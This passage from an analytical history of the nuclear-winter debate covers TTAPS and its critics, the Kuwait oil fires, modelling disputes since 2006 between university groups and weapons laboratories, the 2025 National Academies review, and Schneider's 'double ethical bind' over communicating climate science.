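Maddox complained in *Nature* in March 1984 that the TTAPS authors had still not published the promised discussion of their assumptions, and that their simple model probably exaggerated the cold. He wrote that anyone who refused to believe in a long winter after a nuclear war could "not easily be refuted". He objected more to the TTAPS authors' confidence than to their temperature estimates, and he had good reason to.

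Paul Ehrlich, the lead author of the biologists' paper, was the easiest target for critics. He told the Washington conference that after a full-scale war, the odds were that "you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye". He added that there was no question about the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size, and no need to wait for more research. No calculation in 1983 could support such certainty. Maccabee, a physician who attacked the theory in the magazine *Reason*, also pointed out that Sagan had presented the National Research Council's report as an endorsement of it. Jonathan Katz, a physicist who had sat on the report's committee, wrote to the *New York Times* that the subject needed research and "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled".

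In January 1991, as Iraqi forces began burning Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan and Singer debated the consequences on the ABC television programme *Nightline*. Sagan warned that smoke might rise into the upper atmosphere, disrupt the Asian monsoon and ruin harvests, with effects like those of the Tambora eruption. Singer said that the smoke would reach about 3,000 feet (900 metres) and that rain would remove it within three to five days.

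More than 600 wells eventually burned, and crews put out the last of them in November. The smoke usually rose to about 3 kilometres and sometimes to 6, higher than Singer had said but well short of the stratosphere. The atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew instruments through it that spring and reported their measurements in *Science* in 1992. In parts of the Gulf region the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sun's radiation. The monsoon did not collapse, and Hobbs and Radke judged the global effects probably insignificant because the fires produced fewer particles than expected and the smoke was less black, stayed low and did not last long.

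Sagan admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He wrote that the Gulf had been pitch black at noon and temperatures had fallen by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had escaped. He said he had not stressed enough how uncertain the calculations were. Russell Seitz, the fiercest of the 1980s critics, reduces the episode on his web page *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* to a prophecy that Asia would starve under a frigid pall, followed by "It didn't happen."

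The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, nine months of burning would yield some 900,000 tonnes, less than half of one per cent of the TTAPS baseline, and would release it over months instead of days. An oil well also burns as a single jet of flame, while a burning city heats many square kilometres at once. Simulations by Muench and colleagues showed that the height of a smoke cloud depends strongly on the fire's intensity and on the moisture and stability of the air.

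The Kuwait oil fires did test two things that matter to the theory. Some modellers had found in 1985 that sunlight would warm a layer of soot and make it rise, but in Kuwait this did not carry the smoke to the stratosphere. Burning oil also gave off paler smoke than expected, which matters because a bombed city would burn a lot of oil. Neither result shows how much smoke a hundred burning city centres would produce. On national television, Sagan had applied a theory about a huge quantity of smoke to a small one, and his failed forecast is much better evidence about how he handled uncertainty than about nuclear war.

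### Did the authors choose the worst cases?

Seitz called the TTAPS study "worst-case analysis run amok" in *The National Interest* in 1986. The Australian social scientist Brian Martin made the charge more carefully in *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (1988). He pointed out that the 100-megaton scenario, which many readers took to mean a hundred bombs on a hundred cities, involved a thousand bombs and many burning city centres of just the right size. A militarily realistic 100-megaton war would burn few cities and probably cause little cooling. The TTAPS scenarios also produced similar amounts of smoke from very different wars, which made nuclear winter look less sensitive to targeting than it was.

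Martin also reports, citing MacCracken, that the circulated draft of the TTAPS paper had a baseline war of 10,000 megatons. Reviewers in the closed review found that the smoke density was wrong by a factor of two. The TTAPS authors corrected the error and halved the size of the war, and because the two changes cancelled out, the baseline winter stayed as cold as before. This could look like tuning, but the change may also have been innocent, since 5,000 megatons is close to the 5,750 that Crutzen and Birks had used.

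The charge that the authors picked worst cases is mostly unfair for the temperature calculation. In March 1984 the Air Force group visited four laboratories, including two that design nuclear weapons, and found unanimous agreement that researchers had been responsible and had assumed median values where data were lacking. Spreading the smoke evenly and all at once did make the result colder, as Maccabee complained, but the authors said plainly that they had done this.

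The biologists were much more open to the charge of exaggeration. They built their paper around the 10,000-megaton case because they thought decision-makers should know about the scenarios most likely to cause lasting harm. Martin notes that they raised human extinction only in the summary and conclusion and did not discuss how everyone would die. They overlooked places such as Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep. They counted poor countries' loss of food imports but ignored the food those countries export. They also did not consider that rich countries could stretch their reserves by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals.

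Seitz found a more serious error in Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article, which quoted the biologists' paper as saying that almost any realistic nuclear war between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs. The published paper contains no such sentence. Sagan was presumably quoting a draft, which would make this carelessness rather than invention, but the article still gave readers of a policy journal the strongest claim of all on the authority of a paper that did not make it. By 1990 Turco was telling the *New York Times* that he had never believed nuclear winter alone could wipe out humanity and that this was "a speculation of others, including Carl Sagan".

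Martin thinks the two sides disagreed about what Ehrlich and the TTAPS authors had to prove. They set out to show that a catastrophe was possible, while the critics expected them to show what was most likely. Both questions are legitimate, but trouble arose when statements about what was possible, such as that extinction "cannot be excluded", reached the public as statements about what was most likely.

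### What the cooling implied for policy

In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a 1991 review of the strategic debate, Rueter and Kalil concluded that both hawks and doves had responded ideologically, using the theory to support what they already wanted. Hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear options, modern weapons and missile defence, and doves used it to argue for arms control and disarmament.

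Albert Wohlstetter, a leading American nuclear strategist, made the hawks' case in *Foreign Affairs* in 1985. He argued that if burning cities was the danger, the West should develop precise weapons that could hit military targets and spare the cities. Maccabee also called for fallout shelters and warned that a freeze on new weapons would preserve the large, inaccurate warheads most likely to start fires. Sagan had already answered part of this case, arguing that accurate warheads would make a first strike more tempting and that many military targets lie close to cities.

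The Pentagon's 1985 report to Congress made a similar argument to Wohlstetter's. It expressed "very little confidence" that anyone could soon predict the effects, and cited them as another reason to maintain deterrence and pursue missile defence. The Australian government used nuclear winter to defend its alliance with the United States, reasoning that if everyone would suffer from a war anyway, Australia would gain nothing by removing the American bases.

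Sagan's case for deep cuts depended on his warhead threshold. Thompson and Schneider rejected the threshold because cooling would vary so much from place to place and with the choice of targets. In his 1986 reply Sagan still wanted arsenals below the level at which nuclear winter "could conceivably occur". This policy is coherent for someone who will accept almost no risk of the worst outcome. But no one can calculate how much risk to accept, or how to weigh it against the danger that fewer weapons might deter less well, so Wohlstetter and the other strategists were entitled to object when Sagan called deep cuts inescapable.

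Martin goes further and asks why the case against nuclear war needed nuclear winter, since blast, heat and fallout already give ample reason to avoid such a war. He doubts that the size of one more effect matters much to what governments should do about nuclear war.

### Publicity and political motive

The organisers of the 1983 conference hired the public-relations firm Porter Novelli before any scientific journal had published the work. According to Seitz, they paid an $80,000 retainer before the closed meeting in Cambridge began to review it. The firm's chairman later put the cost of the whole campaign at $100,000. Maccabee compared such arrangements with attempts to manipulate the stock market, which is absurd, since nobody stood to profit financially from the predicted cooling. Seitz's complaint about missing details was stronger, because a press campaign is much easier to forgive when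 critics can check the calculations behind it. The *Science* paper cited a fuller, 136-page account as "in preparation", and Seitz wrote in 1986 that it was still unpublished.

Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that research on nuclear winter had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He objected that results had reached popular magazines before peer review and that the modellers had failed to quantify their uncertainties. Schneider, Thompson and Covey disputed his hints about political motives and defended their work as a normal progression of research. Muench and colleagues thought that Emanuel's remarks would have been more relevant two years earlier, when journalists were picking up results from meetings with little review.

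Seitz made the charge of political motive most fully. In *The National Interest* and then the *Wall Street Journal*, he described the theory as a product of the peace movement that advertised "mere conjecture as hard fact" and weakened the Western alliance. The TTAPS authors defended their peer review and cited studies that agreed with them. They also attacked Seitz himself. Turco called him a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific paper. Martin found that Seitz had a Harvard appointment, had been an investment firm's director of technology assessment, and had published peer-reviewed work.

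Seitz's most damaging evidence was a set of scornful remarks by eminent physicists. Martin wrote to the physicists and asked whether they had made the remarks.

| Scientist | What Seitz reported | The scientist's own account, 1987–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson | TTAPS was "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | He did not believe he had ever said it, but could not prove it |
| Richard Feynman | The authors did not know what they were talking about | He could not remember whether the quotation was exact |
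| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Correct |
| Victor Weisskopf | "The science is terrible", but perhaps the psychology was good | He did not remember it; he thought the science "unreliable" and nuclear winter "rather plausible" |
| Kosta Tsipis | A Soviet scientist had called the modellers fools | The remark concerned one-dimensional models only |

The TTAPS authors handled the last of these badly too. They wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". Tsipis wrote in a memo that he had agreed with Sagan on a simplified denial, limited to three-dimensional models, and that the published letter simplified it further. The TTAPS authors also cited the transcript of the Cambridge meeting, which Seitz said Sagan had repeatedly refused to release.

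The novelist Michael Crichton revived the quotations in a 2003 lecture at the California Institute of Technology, including the one Dyson had disowned sixteen years earlier. He argued that the TTAPS calculation multiplied quantities nobody could know, and that a publicity campaign had then presented the result as a scientific consensus. The complaint about unknown quantities was reasonable in 1983, but by 2003 Crichton was overlooking two decades of work on fuel, smoke and rain.

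Politics shaped the subject. Martin observes that the peace movement of the early 1980s gave scientists a reason to study nuclear war and journalists a reason to report their findings. He also found that the critics' positions were consistent with their earlier ones. Maddox had long opposed predictions of environmental doom, and Singer had disputed that supersonic aircraft would seriously harm the ozone layer. An outsider can use such motives to decide which assumptions to check for slant. Only evidence about smoke can show whether those assumptions are slanted, and the critics were sometimes right about smoke.

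Two later histories side with the nuclear-winter authors against Seitz and Crichton on the main point. Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) treats the work as serious research caught up in the politics of the Reagan years. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), describe the falling estimates as ordinary scientific correction by climate modellers who agreed that the effect was real but argued about its size. They see Seitz's article as an early example of the attacks that climate scientists later faced. Their account of the modellers fits the record well, but it fits Sagan's and Ehrlich's public statements less well, because corrections in the journals did little to inform the tens of millions of people who had received *Parade*.

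### The claim of Soviet involvement

Critics made several claims about the Soviet Union, some much better supported than others. There is good evidence that Soviet officials used nuclear winter as propaganda. The Pentagon said so in its 1985 report, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Seitz worried that Moscow was using the theory to weaken NATO's will. Martin writes that Soviet scientists seem to have stressed the worst effects even more than Western scientists did. But he also notes that some of the Soviet scientists were close to Mikhail Gorbachev and seem to have used the theory to influence Soviet disarmament proposals, which suggests that they believed it.

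Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, made the much larger claim that the KGB had created the theory to stop the United States from putting new missiles in Europe. Pete Earley published Tretyakov's account in *Comrade J* in 2008. It rests on one man's recollection a quarter of a century after the events. The theory also has well-documented origins elsewhere. A Swedish journal asked Crutzen for an article on the atmosphere, and the TTAPS authors had earlier worked on Martian dust.

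The Pentagon's hostile account also contradicts the idea that the Soviets invented nuclear winter. The Pentagon complained that useful technical work had flowed "almost all one-way", from the Americans to the Soviets, and dismissed the Soviet climate model as a borrowed and obsolete American one. Vladimir Aleksandrov, who ran that model in Moscow, told an audience at MIT in 1984 that it showed less cooling than TTAPS because it included the oceans. He would have had little reason to volunteer this if he had been under orders to frighten the West.

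Aleksandrov disappeared in March 1985 while attending a meeting in Spain, and his colleagues never heard from him again. His disappearance has encouraged stories of espionage ever since, but it is not evidence of where the theory came from, because Crutzen and Birks had published it three years earlier.

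## Nuclear-winter research since 2006 and what it says about the 1983 warning

After the Cold War, most scientists stopped studying nuclear winter because the arsenals were shrinking and a war between the superpowers seemed much less likely. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, dates the revival to 2007, when several researchers from the 1980s returned to the subject. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and Brian Toon, one of the five TTAPS authors, led the work. They worried about the spread of nuclear weapons to smaller powers and wanted to know whether the reduced American and Russian arsenals could still cause a nuclear winter. New climate models let them simulate soot in the stratosphere and the slow cooling of the oceans over years instead of weeks.

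Their best-known case is a war in which India and Pakistan explode a hundred 15-kiloton bombs over cities, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The combined 1.5 megatons is 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the TTAPS baseline. Robock, Toon and their colleagues estimated that the fires would put about 5 million tonnes of black carbon, the part of soot that absorbs most light, into the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) gives the resulting cooling as 1 to 2 °C. In the university groups' simulations, the soot stayed up for 8 to 15 years.

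By the calculation used for the TTAPS smoke, 5 million tonnes of soot spread over the Northern Hemisphere would block about 9 per cent of direct sunlight. The true loss would be larger, because pure black carbon absorbs more light than the calculation assumes, but midday would still look normally bright. The soot lasts because it heats the air around it, and the warm air carries it up above the height where rain could wash it out.

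The modellers did not call this a nuclear winter, but they were worried about food. One study suggested that China's rice harvest would fall significantly for a decade. According to Ross, they found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with today's smaller arsenals, could make the Earth as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last Ice Age, some 18,000 years ago, or colder.

Most of the deaths in such a war would come from hunger. In the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon wrote that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, a number approaching the population of the planet. He called these possible deaths difficult to predict. The larger figure includes deaths from the collapse of trade and government, which could starve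 people even if the sky stayed clear.

### The weapons laboratories' answer

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, re-examined the same hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. They simulated the spread of a city fire together with the rise of its smoke. Most of the simulated soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it quickly, and they concluded that significant global cooling was very unlikely.

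In 2020, scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the climate effect depended on how much fuel the cities held. In what they called a worst case, every bomb started a firestorm in a city with as much fuel as wartime Hamburg. The smoke rose high enough to cool the planet, but it lasted about four years instead of 8 to 15. When they cut the fuel to roughly the Los Alamos level, the smoke stayed low and did not affect the global climate.

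Ross sees a split between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly find severe effects, and scientists at the weapons laboratories, who mostly doubt them. He points out that severe effects would weaken the case for a nuclear first strike, an option some strategists want to keep. As an example, he cites Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist who in 2023 answered a technical question about soot and then warned that the subject had implications for national security. Ross accepts that the university groups' critics are often right about the science, but he complains that the laboratories don't work with those groups.

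The Livermore results don't fit his pattern well, because weapons scientists there confirmed that a firestorm could lift smoke high enough to affect the climate, which the Los Alamos group disputed. Money and loyalty may explain which questions a laboratory studies, but not why two weapons laboratories disagreed.

### From a burning city to the stratosphere

Both sides largely agree that a large mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by an American expert committee, gives the usual formula for the soot from a fire, which multiplies the area burned by the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the soot produced per kilogram burned. Only some of that soot reaches the stratosphere.

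The Livermore group gave each fire a radius of 2 kilometres, or an area of 12.6 square kilometres. A hundred such fires must each yield 50,000 tonnes of soot to reach a total of 5 million tonnes. At Hamburg's fuel density, each would yield that much if all the fuel burned and 2.5 per cent of it became soot. The table uses the same assumptions and varies only the fuel.

| Fuel per square metre of ground | Where the figure comes from | Soot from 100 fires |
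|---|---|---|
| 160 kg | Livermore's worst case, close to Hamburg in 1943 | 5.0 million tonnes |
| 40 kg | Usual minimum for a firestorm | 1.3 million tonnes |
| 17.5 kg | Middle of a 1991 estimate for American cities | 0.55 million tonnes |
| 10 kg | Roughly the Los Alamos assumption | 0.31 million tonnes |

Toon's group had reasonably estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person, but a later survey of Washington, D.C., found that the figure ranged from 3 to 38 tonnes depending on the type of district.

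The Los Alamos group objected that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, but concrete buildings still contain furniture, doors and paper. In the early 1990s, surveyors found an average of 30 kilograms of burnable material per square metre of floor in 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, in northern India. If four-storey blocks like these covered a third of a district, the district would have 40 kilograms per square metre of ground. That is far below Hamburg's figure, but four times the Los Alamos figure and just enough for a firestorm by the usual rule.

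In a firestorm, many fires merge under one rising column of hot air. The column draws in wind from all sides, and the fire burns nearly everything. A firestorm is usually said to require about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and at least 1.3 square kilometres on fire. Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter as much area as the one in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn.

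The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions for a firestorm. Most modellers assume that every bomb starts one. This assumption favours the university side, since the average American city falls well short of the fuel requirement. But the evidence for that requirement is weak. The researchers who set it used their own estimate for Hiroshima, the lowest value in a handful of wartime cases, and nobody has shown that a firestorm needs that much fuel.

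Toon and his colleagues replied in 2019 that the distinction between firestorms and conflagrations may matter less than people think, because a conflagration, a fire whose front moves with the wind, might burn as much fuel and send its smoke as high. Some wildfires with moving fronts have put smoke directly into the stratosphere, so this is possible, though many never do.

Nobody has good measurements of how much soot burning buildings produce, and Toon says there are none at all. This uncertainty could weaken either side's case. The Los Alamos simulation produced roughly 70 per cent as much soot as the university groups assumed, from much less fuel. Reisner's group must therefore have turned far more of the fuel into soot than the table shows, or burned a larger area. Its estimate of the cooling was low mainly because of where the soot went.

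The colour of the smoke matters as well as the amount. Some university simulations put pure black carbon into the stratosphere, but real smoke also contains organic carbon, which is paler. The National Academies committee cites a study that reproduced the rise of Australian wildfire smoke with only 2.5 per cent black carbon. Smoke from cities would probably be blacker than that, but pure black carbon heats up faster and climbs higher than any real mixture, so simulations that use it probably keep the soot aloft too long. This may partly explain why Livermore, which included organic carbon, got four years.

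In the Livermore simulations, smoke that stopped at 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate, and the effect grew as hotter fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere. Plumes rise higher when there is more fuel or the air is damp, and wind keeps them lower. The Hamburg plume of July 1943 rose to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres.

The best new evidence comes from the Australian fires of 2019–20. Satellites tracked a body of smoke as sunlight lifted it from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Modellers had predicted such lifting in the 1980s, but it was not observed in the smoke from Kuwait's oil wells, so this is a success for the theory. However, violent storm clouds above the fires had carried the Australian smoke to the edge of the stratosphere before sunlight lifted it further.

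The committee used these fires to estimate the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. The fires released about 7.5 million tonnes of fine particles (give or take 5 million), of which about 1.1 million (give or take 0.9 million) reached the stratosphere. The committee calculated an average share of 28 per cent, with an uncertainty almost as large. Dividing 1.1 million by 7.5 million gives only 15 per cent. The average is higher because the committee drew many possible values at random, and the draws with very little smoke at the ground produced very large shares. Its summary figure of "about a quarter" is therefore only a rough guide, even for forest fires.

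Water vapour condensing in the plume gives off heat, which can push the smoke several kilometres higher, but the water can also wash soot out on the way up. Most modellers have left out much of these effects because they have treated smoke as something the air merely carries. The committee called the removal of soot by rain a major unknown. Edward Teller had made much the same complaint in the 1980s.

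Errors in these links multiply. If each of the five is uncertain by a factor of two, the soot estimate could be 32 times too high or too low. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical combined error would be nearer a factor of five. A fivefold difference in soot is still enough to separate a food crisis from cooling that farmers would hardly notice.

### What the National Academies would not say

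Congress ordered the 2025 National Academies study in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, paid for it. The committee saw classified work on smoke estimates and then reviewed the open literature. It did no modelling of its own, and its mandate left out radioactive fallout.

The committee wrote four scenarios for future modellers, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile, whereas some earlier studies had assumed all of it. The committee also thought that military planners would aim mostly at targets outside cities, so there would be less fuel to burn and less soot.

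The National Academies committee's clearest judgement was that knowledge of the climate system is "relatively robust", while much less is understood about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The committee declined to analyse the outcomes of its own four scenarios because it considered this outside the study. It also mostly avoided ranking the competing studies, and recommended a programme of systematic comparisons between models.

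The committee was less reserved in its discussion of ecosystems, where it wrote that, on the available evidence, even a regional war would cause "substantial drops in temperatures". Los Alamos disputes this, and the committee did not explain why it treated the question as settled there.

The committee's refusal to forecast was reasonable, given how little anyone knows about burning cities. But if the link from soot to cooling is robust, the committee could have listed the cooling to expect from 1, 5 or 50 million tonnes of stratospheric soot without taking sides in the argument about fires. That would have given readers something to plan with, and the committee itself observed that the need for policy is greatest where the uncertainty is greatest.

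At the launch, its members urged researchers to study the "realm of possible outcomes" instead of extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*. That is good advice, but the research needs funding, and Toon wrote in October 2026 that no federal agency had yet set up a research programme.

### The Ukraine study and the UN panel

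In 2026 Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter modelled a nuclear war on the border between Russia and Ukraine. Piacente reports the main results in a Spanish newspaper article, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar…*. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C on average in the first year, with cooling of up to 5 °C in parts of Russia and 4 °C in parts of the United States. Rainfall declines over mid-latitude farmland, and the climate stays disturbed for about six years. About 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot falls in the Southern Hemisphere.

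These results assume that 5 million tonnes of black carbon is already in the stratosphere. The Exeter group took that amount from earlier studies of limited war so that it could compare results, which is a sound reason for a modeller. But the study can't show that a small war in Ukraine would produce so much soot. In the calculation above, 5 million tonnes takes a hundred firestorms in cities as full of fuel as Hamburg, with no soot lost on the way up. A few weapons fired at troops and airfields would produce far less. Piacente warns that even a "small" conflict could set off a planetary crisis, but doesn't make clear that the amount of soot, and so the size of the crisis, was assumed.

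A United Nations panel is reviewing the consequences of nuclear war, from local damage to global effects. Ross expects its report in 2027. It would be the first UN study of the environmental effects of nuclear war since 1988. The panel was still at work when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* appeared in November 2026.

### How the 1983 warning holds up

The basic idea of the 1983 warning has survived. Scouras and colleagues, who work at a laboratory that advises the American military, consider it well understood that bombs start fires, that soot from fires can reach the stratosphere, and that soot there cools the ground. They also credit the TTAPS authors with discovering a danger that the government's own weapons-effects scientists had known nothing about.

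The 1983 numbers were wrong in both directions. The TTAPS model made the land too cold, mainly because it had no sea winds and no seasons. It assumed 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre in city centres, about five times the later estimate for American cities as a whole, though dense centres can hold that much. Its assumption that suburban fires would burn 15 kilograms per square metre looks better, since that is within the later range of 14 to 21 if nearly everything burns.

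The 1983 group probably underestimated how long a nuclear winter would last. In its scenario, only about 3.5 million tonnes of black carbon from burning cities reached the stratosphere, according to the National Academies. Robock and Toon now calculate a larger amount from a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. If sunlight lifts city smoke as it lifted the Australian smoke, much more of the soot in the 1983 scenario would have risen above the rain, and the cold would have lasted for years. Critics who remember only the retreat from −25 °C tend to overlook this longer duration.

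Sagan's clearest error was his overconfidence. He told *Parade*'s readers that only "points of detail" remained in dispute, but those details included the fuel, the soot and the rain, which are still uncertain more than forty years later. According to Scouras and colleagues, such uncertainties make the difference between a severe winter and a moderate one, or between a moderate one and one that is barely perceptible. Confident dismissal of nuclear winter is no better founded. Scouras and colleagues write that many military and political leaders dismiss it as a hypothesis that scientists debunked in the late 1980s. No one has debunked it, and a single Los Alamos simulation that a sister laboratory only partly supports is not enough to do so.

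The emphasis of the 1983 warning also looks worse now. Sagan led with deep cold and possible human extinction, but the best-supported danger is harvest failure, which needs only a few degrees of cooling. Toon now writes mainly about food and lists the weak points in the argument, which is a great improvement on 1983. He still compares nuclear war with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, though he says the asteroid was more extreme.

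The overstatement may have done lasting harm. Scouras and colleagues think that some government scientists were embarrassed at having missed the effect, and that their embarrassment turned into resentment and then scepticism. They think the nuclear-winter scientists made this worse by promoting unrealistic disarmament plans and attacking the morality of people who supported deterrence. Scouras and colleagues find that the possibility of nuclear winter has had very little influence, if any, on American nuclear strategy.

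## Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind", 1988–1996

In 1988 the United States had a severe drought, heat waves and forest fires, and the temperature in Washington passed 38 °C. The Mississippi fell so low that riverboats stopped running, as Hansen (2021) recalls in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs. Reporters, politicians and business groups asked Stephen Schneider, who had helped to lower the nuclear-winter estimates two years earlier, whether the greenhouse effect was to blame. The greenhouse effect is the trapping of heat near the ground by gases such as carbon dioxide and methane.

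James Hansen testified to a Senate committee in hot weather on 23 June 1988. Tim Wirth, the senator who organised the hearing, later said he had chosen a time when Washington was historically very hot, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Shabecoff (1988) reported in *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells US Senate* that scientists had until then been cautious about linking recent warmth to the greenhouse effect. In the hearing, published as *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) concluded that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that he could ascribe the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to make heat waves more likely.

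### What Hansen was 99 per cent sure of

Hansen's famous figure of 99 per cent was his confidence that the warming trend was real, a narrower claim than most people remember. The globe was about 0.4 °C warmer than its 1950–80 average, and he put the probability of so much warming by chance at about 1 per cent. In his oral statement he gave no number for the claim that greenhouse gases had caused the warming. He argued for that claim from the size of the warming, which matched his model, and from details such as a cooling stratosphere, where he said the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge". He then said that, in his opinion, the greenhouse effect was changing the climate.

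The Associated Press reported that Hansen saw only a 1 per cent chance that he was wrong to blame rising temperatures on man-made gases. Schneider conflated the two claims in much the same way when he defended Hansen before a House subcommittee in May 1989, in testimony that became a chapter called *Global Warming*. Twenty years after the hearing, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* described Hansen as "99 percent certain" that pollution was warming the Earth and causing droughts and heat waves.

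Even the narrower claim contains an easy mistake. If natural variation alone would produce this much warming 1 per cent of the time, it does not follow that there is a 1 per cent chance that natural variation alone caused it. Suppose that the greenhouse effect, if real and strong enough, would produce this much warming half the time. Someone who thought beforehand that this explanation had a 50 per cent chance of being right should end up 98 per cent sure of it, but someone who started at 1 per cent should reach only about 34 per cent. Hansen had good reason to start nearer 50 per cent, since nobody in the field doubted that the gases trap heat. But the 99 per cent came partly from that prior knowledge, not just from the temperature record.

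Hansen told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect", and the Associated Press reported this in its opening sentence, but most coverage that summer gave the opposite impression. Schneider told the subcommittee that many atmospheric scientists, unaware of what Hansen had said, believed the news reports and were understandably angry. In September, while some of these scientists met at the National Academy of Sciences to discuss faults in the temperature records, Kevin Trenberth and colleagues announced that unusual temperatures in the tropical Pacific might have pushed storms away from the United States. Headline writers then declared that the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought, although Hansen had never claimed that it had.

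Newspapers also printed attacks on the "hysteria", including one in August by S. Fred Singer, who had led the newspaper criticism of the TTAPS paper. In January 1989 the climatologist Patrick Michaels argued in the *Washington Post* that growing cities had warmed the thermometers near them, so there might have been little or no global warming. Hansen's group had found about 0.8 °C of warming in a century, and the correction for American cities was about 0.3 °C. Schneider calculated that even if the whole world had needed so large a correction, about 0.5 °C of warming would have remained.

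Schneider called much of this debate artificial, but part of it was real. He told the subcommittee that scientists would need another decade, or possibly two, to be sure they had detected the greenhouse effect in the temperature record. Hansen had told the Senate that they had already detected it. The two largely agreed on how much warming to expect but differed in how much confidence they expressed. In June 1989 *Science* covered the dispute under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", which All Our Yesterdays' *James Hansen versus the World* calls a bad title for a good article about what most researchers thought.

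### The 1988 editorial and the loaded dice

Schneider had been explaining climate research to the press since 1971, when his colleagues on a modelling team made him, their most junior member, the spokesman, according to *Climate Scientist Stephen Schneider Versus the Sceptics* (2014). In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial in *Climatic Change*, the journal he founded and edited, Schneider (1988) wrote that he was pleased to see the public take an interest at last, but that reporters had made the link between the heat and the greenhouse effect credible mostly by repeating it. He feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, which was quite possible, scientists could lose both the public's attention and some of their own credibility.

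Schneider then set out what he called a "double ethical bind", a year before the interview that made the phrase notorious. Scientists must be loyal to a method that requires them to keep testing their ideas, so they fill their public comments with caveats. Most of them also want to make the world better, which in this case means reducing the harm from rapid climate change. He thought this wish also obliged them to admit openly the values behind it and to put effort into promoting it.

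Television made it hard to do all of this at once. A twenty-second item on a national programme might reach 50 million Americans but left no time for hedged statements, and a scientist who wanted to influence the public had to be on the programme. Schneider had no formula for the balance between "being effective and being honest". He asked each scientist to look for phrases that the public could understand and that did not do "too much damage" to the complexity of the science, which implies that some damage was acceptable. He also warned scientists who preferred to stay silent that others would describe their work for them, perhaps badly.

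Schneider's own attempt at such a phrase was a comparison with dice. He asked readers to imagine a region's summer as a throw of dice with, say, 120 faces, some warm, some cold, some wet and some dry. Greenhouse gases replace a few of the cold faces with warm ones. A single hot summer can't show whether the dice are loaded, because fair dice also produce hot summers.

Hansen's figures for Washington can be represented well by a 120-sided die. He defined a hot summer as one that would have ranked among the hottest third in 1950–80, so 40 faces would be hot for that period. His model gave a probability of 55 to 70 per cent for the 1990s, or 66 to 84 hot faces. An onlooker might think it equally likely that a die has 40 hot faces or 72.

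| What the onlooker sees | How sure the onlooker should be that the die is loaded |
|---|---|
| One hot summer | 64% |
| One summer that is not hot | 38% |
| Ten summers, six of them hot | 82% |
| Twenty summers, twelve of them hot | 95% |

The hot summer of 1988 was therefore weak evidence of warming in Washington, and the cold summer that Schneider dreaded would have been weak evidence against it. The loaded die still comes up without a hot face two times in five. Had reporters used the dice in July 1988, one cool year would have done scientists little harm. (The global record, which averages over many regions, settles the question faster than one city's summers do.)

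The loaded-dice metaphor conveys uncertainty better than urgency, however, because the obvious way to test a suspect die is to keep throwing it. Schneider saw this and added that while people waited for more evidence, they would commit themselves to a larger change of climate.

### The *Discover* passage, sentence by sentence

In October 1989 *Discover* magazine published an interview in which Schneider described the bind to the writer Jonathan Schell. The table traces the nine sentences of the passage that became famous through a *Detroit News* editorial, Julian Simon's March 1996 article in the physicists' newsletter *APS News*, and a 2014 legal brief.

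| Sentence in *Discover* | *Detroit News* | Simon, 1996 | Legal brief, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientists promise the whole truth, so "we must include all the doubts" | Cut short: the promise and the doubts are gone | Dropped | Kept |
| 2. Scientists are also human beings | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
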